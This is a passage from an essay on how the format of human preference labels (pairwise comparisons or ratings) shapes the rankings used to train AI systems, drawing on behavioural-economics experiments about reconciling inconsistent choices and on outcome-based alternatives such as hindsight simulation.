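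Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even an improved model of how people answer will still be somewhat inaccurate, which is one reason they changed the labeling procedure instead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behavior caused large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved.

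For the sleep answers, the recovered preference favors the plan if the developer assumes that comparisons are accurate, and the sentence if the developer assumes that ratings are. Mellers and colleagues made a similar assumption to infer shared values for gambles, that people combine those values by different rules in different formats. A recovered preference can be independent of every format the model covers, but it still depends on which format effects the model's writer chose to treat as errors.

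### What people settle on when they see the conflict

A developer could leave that decision to the annotator. The screen would show the message "You picked the plan, but you gave the single sentence a higher rating" and let the annotator change either answer, both or neither. Economists have tried this with other kinds of conflict.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments. Some choices appeared twice in different forms. For example, students chose between two lotteries once with each lottery shown in several stages and once with the stages combined into overall probabilities. Under standard theory, the form should not affect the choice. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for the answers to be the same or different.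 The student could then revise them.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the average rate of inconsistency between forms fell from 22.4% in their first answers to 8.4% at the end. Circular choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. The researchers estimated that the random variation in answers fell by 70%, and found no systematic change in how much risk the students wanted to take.

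To check whether students changed answers just because someone asked, the researchers also let them revise answers that were already consistent. Students revised 46.0% of the time when their answers conflicted and 1.9% of the time when they did not. This is good evidence that they weren't revising at random, but they may still have felt pressure to be consistent. A student who takes the question as a hint has a reason to change conflicting answers but not matching ones. Benjamin and colleagues call such pressure the central limitation of this kind of experiment. One type of inconsistency, related to comparing outcomes with what might have happened instead, did not become less common, so the students weren't simply agreeing to everything.

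Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by having people endorse a rule before they broke it. They offered 110 participants, mostly students, simple rules that could make decisions for them. One rule would choose A over C for anyone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants could accept the rule or decide for themselves, and either option could affect how much money they received. About 85% accepted each of the six standard rules, while only about 10% accepted rules that did the opposite.

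The participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not (30% and 24% of the time). When the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, they responded as follows:

| Response to the conflict | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% |
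| Left the conflict in place | 37% |

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the overall result hid large differences between the rules. People corrected their choices significantly more often to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules: the rule about A, B and C, and the rule that adding a third option should not change which of two options a person prefers. Few people had accepted the opposites of the other four, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers tested 451 new participants and confirmed the result for the rule about adding an option, although the effects were smaller.

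The evidence for independence, another standard rule, is more troubling. In an online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases and to fit its opposite in 31% of cases. Some people may therefore change their choices to fit whatever rule they have accepted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that both of the main ways of confronting people with conflicts between their choices and a rule involve some "education" or "preaching".

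None of these experiments asked people to reconcile a comparison with a rating. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews came closest. Most people in them eventually changed a choice or a price, but under increasing pressure.

For the sleep answers, how the developer presents the conflict could easily determine how the annotator resolves it. Showing both answers side by side recreates the comparison, so the items missing from the single sentence will again be obvious. Showing one answer with the instruction "Imagine getting only this answer at 2 a.m." recreates the conditions of the separate rating. A developer could test for this effect by randomly assigning annotators with the same conflict to different screens. If 70% chose the plan after one screen and 40% after the other, the result of reconciliation would still depend on the procedure. Equal rates would suggest that the result was at least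 independent of those two screens.

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would prefer after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubt that such a preference exists. In a 2016 critique, they say the usual model treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions, and they argue that psychologists have given no reason to believe in the inner agent. An annotator who understands both sleep answers and reasons perfectly might still favor the plan when the two are side by side and the sentence when it stands alone. If neither judgment involves an error, correcting errors will not resolve the conflict between them.

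Slovic raises the same doubt about preferences when he asks "in what sense do they exist?" if different procedures produce different orders. One answer, which Benjamin and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that a latent preference can be useful without existing inside the person, as an account of what matters to them that they can accept or dispute. On this reading, the annotator who settles on the plan has made a judgment they are willing to stand by, even if they did not discover a preference they already had. That judgment may be enough when annotators exercise authority, but it does not show that their earlier rating was a mistake.

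### An outcome outside the labels

A developer could also ignore the labels, give each sleep answer to a random half of a group of users, and measure how long each half sleeps over the next month. The result would not depend on how anyone feels about the answers on first reading.

Such an experiment would need many users. Suppose the plan adds five minutes of sleep a night compared with the single sentence, and users' average nightly sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. The developer would need about 4,500 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the experiment would compare only one pair of responses.

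*RLHS* (2025) proposes an easier substitute. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulation of what happens after the user receives a response before asking for feedback. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, AI systems trained on this feedback served users' interests significantly better than those trained on immediate feedback, while user satisfaction stayed high.

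Showing evaluators a simulated outcome directly addresses the problem that annotators judge advice before anyone has tried it. For the sleep answers, however, the verdict would depend on the simulation. In one version, the user gives up on the plan after two evenings because it has too many steps. In another, the note about seeing a clinician leads the user to discover a treatable illness. The researchers acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complicated, multi-stage processes. Evaluators also still have to answer in some format, such as comparing two simulated months or rating each one separately, and these two formats could conflict again. Hindsight gives evaluators better information, but it does not make their answers independent of how the developer asks.

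Records of what users do can be collected without asking them anything, but these records also depend on a procedure. *Too Good to Be Real* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied votes on 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. An answer's vote count depends on how many people see it, how busy the site is and how long it has been posted, so the researchers ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question. This removes differences in how popular the questions are, but earlier answers may still have had more time to collect votes.

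They also found that language models asked to write more popular answers added evidence and step-by-step explanations, but real votes were more strongly related to emotional appeal and memorable wording. Explicit reasoning had a weak negative relation to votes. A developer who used votes to choose between the sleep answers might therefore reward a sentence catchier than either, without learning which advice helps people sleep.

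Some tasks have much better outside criteria than others:

| Task | Possible criterion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Results of automatic tests | Readability and untested behavior |
| Solving a math problem | A check of the answer or proof | The clarity of the explanation |
| Answering a factual question | Specialists' checks of each claim | Whether the answer includes the right facts |
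| Giving advice about sleep or savings | Later sleep or savings | Side effects and the effort involved |
| Writing a condolence note or an essay | None without asking people | – |

Style and similar qualities have the fewest outside criteria, and developers depend most on preference labels for them. Outside criteria can still settle part of a judgment, such as whether the dose limits in the sleeping pill example are correct.

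The developer also has to choose which outcome to measure. The plan might add five minutes of sleep but make people worry more about sleeping. Overall well-being would seem to cover both effects, but Bernheim argues that measuring it directly and inferring it from choices both raise serious conceptual difficulties. If the developer measures it with a survey, the result may again depend on the response format. A measure such as minutes of sleep is independent of the format of the preference labels, but only because the developer has decided that minutes of sleep are what matters.

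### Who chooses the set of procedures

Under Bernheim and Rangel's relation, the rankings depend on which formats are included, and adding a format can only remove rankings. In Bansal and colleagues' data, 69.0% of pairs have a winner under comparisons alone and 59.0% under ratings alone, compared with 27.3% when both have to agree. A developer who tried to be independent of every conceivable format, including confusing and manipulative ones, might have no rankings left.

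Bernheim and Rangel identify ancillary conditions by imagining that someone else chooses for the person. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the color still matters to that person, so it is part of the option. When the person would have chosen is a feature of the choice, so it is an ancillary condition. By this test, headings are part of an AI response because the user will see them, while the annotator's rating scale is an ancillary condition because the user never encounters it.

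The presence of a second response on the screen is harder to classify. It is part of how the annotator chooses, but seeing an answer alone is also part of most users' experience. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will classify such conditions differently, and say their method helps identify the source of a disagreement.

They also let analysts exclude some choices, and suggest doing so when the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before crossing the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. For the sleep answers, a developer could ask the annotator whether the single sentence mentions when to see a clinician. If the annotator wrongly says yes, that is a good reason to discard the rating. If the annotator knows the advice is missing and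 still rates the sentence higher, this test gives no reason to discard the rating.

Other ways to choose between formats are less convincing. A developer might trust the simplest format, probably the pairwise comparison. Bernheim and Rangel see some merit in this if people process simple choices more accurately, but rankings based only on pairs can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Going with the majority of formats doesn't work well either, because the number of formats is arbitrary. A developer could turn one comparison screen into ten by changing its color, and those ten would outnumber a single rating screen. People might also understand the responses best in the less common format.

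Annotators' choice of which format to trust also depends on the conditions under which they make it, even if letting them choose seems more respectful. The developer could ask them differently and get a different answer, then ask which answer to trust, and so on indefinitely. The screen where annotators reconcile two labels has the same problem. At some point, the developer has to prioritize one answer for a reason that doesn't come from the answers themselves.

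Who may give that reason depends on the annotators' job. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers can choose the formats. If annotators exercise authority on behalf of the public, the designers should not be able to determine which response wins by choosing the format, so the public or its representatives also need some say in the procedure. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that anyone who disputes a decision to discard certain choices should check how the conclusions change when those choices are included. Developers could make this possible for preference labels by publishing the results from each format and their reasons for excluding any.
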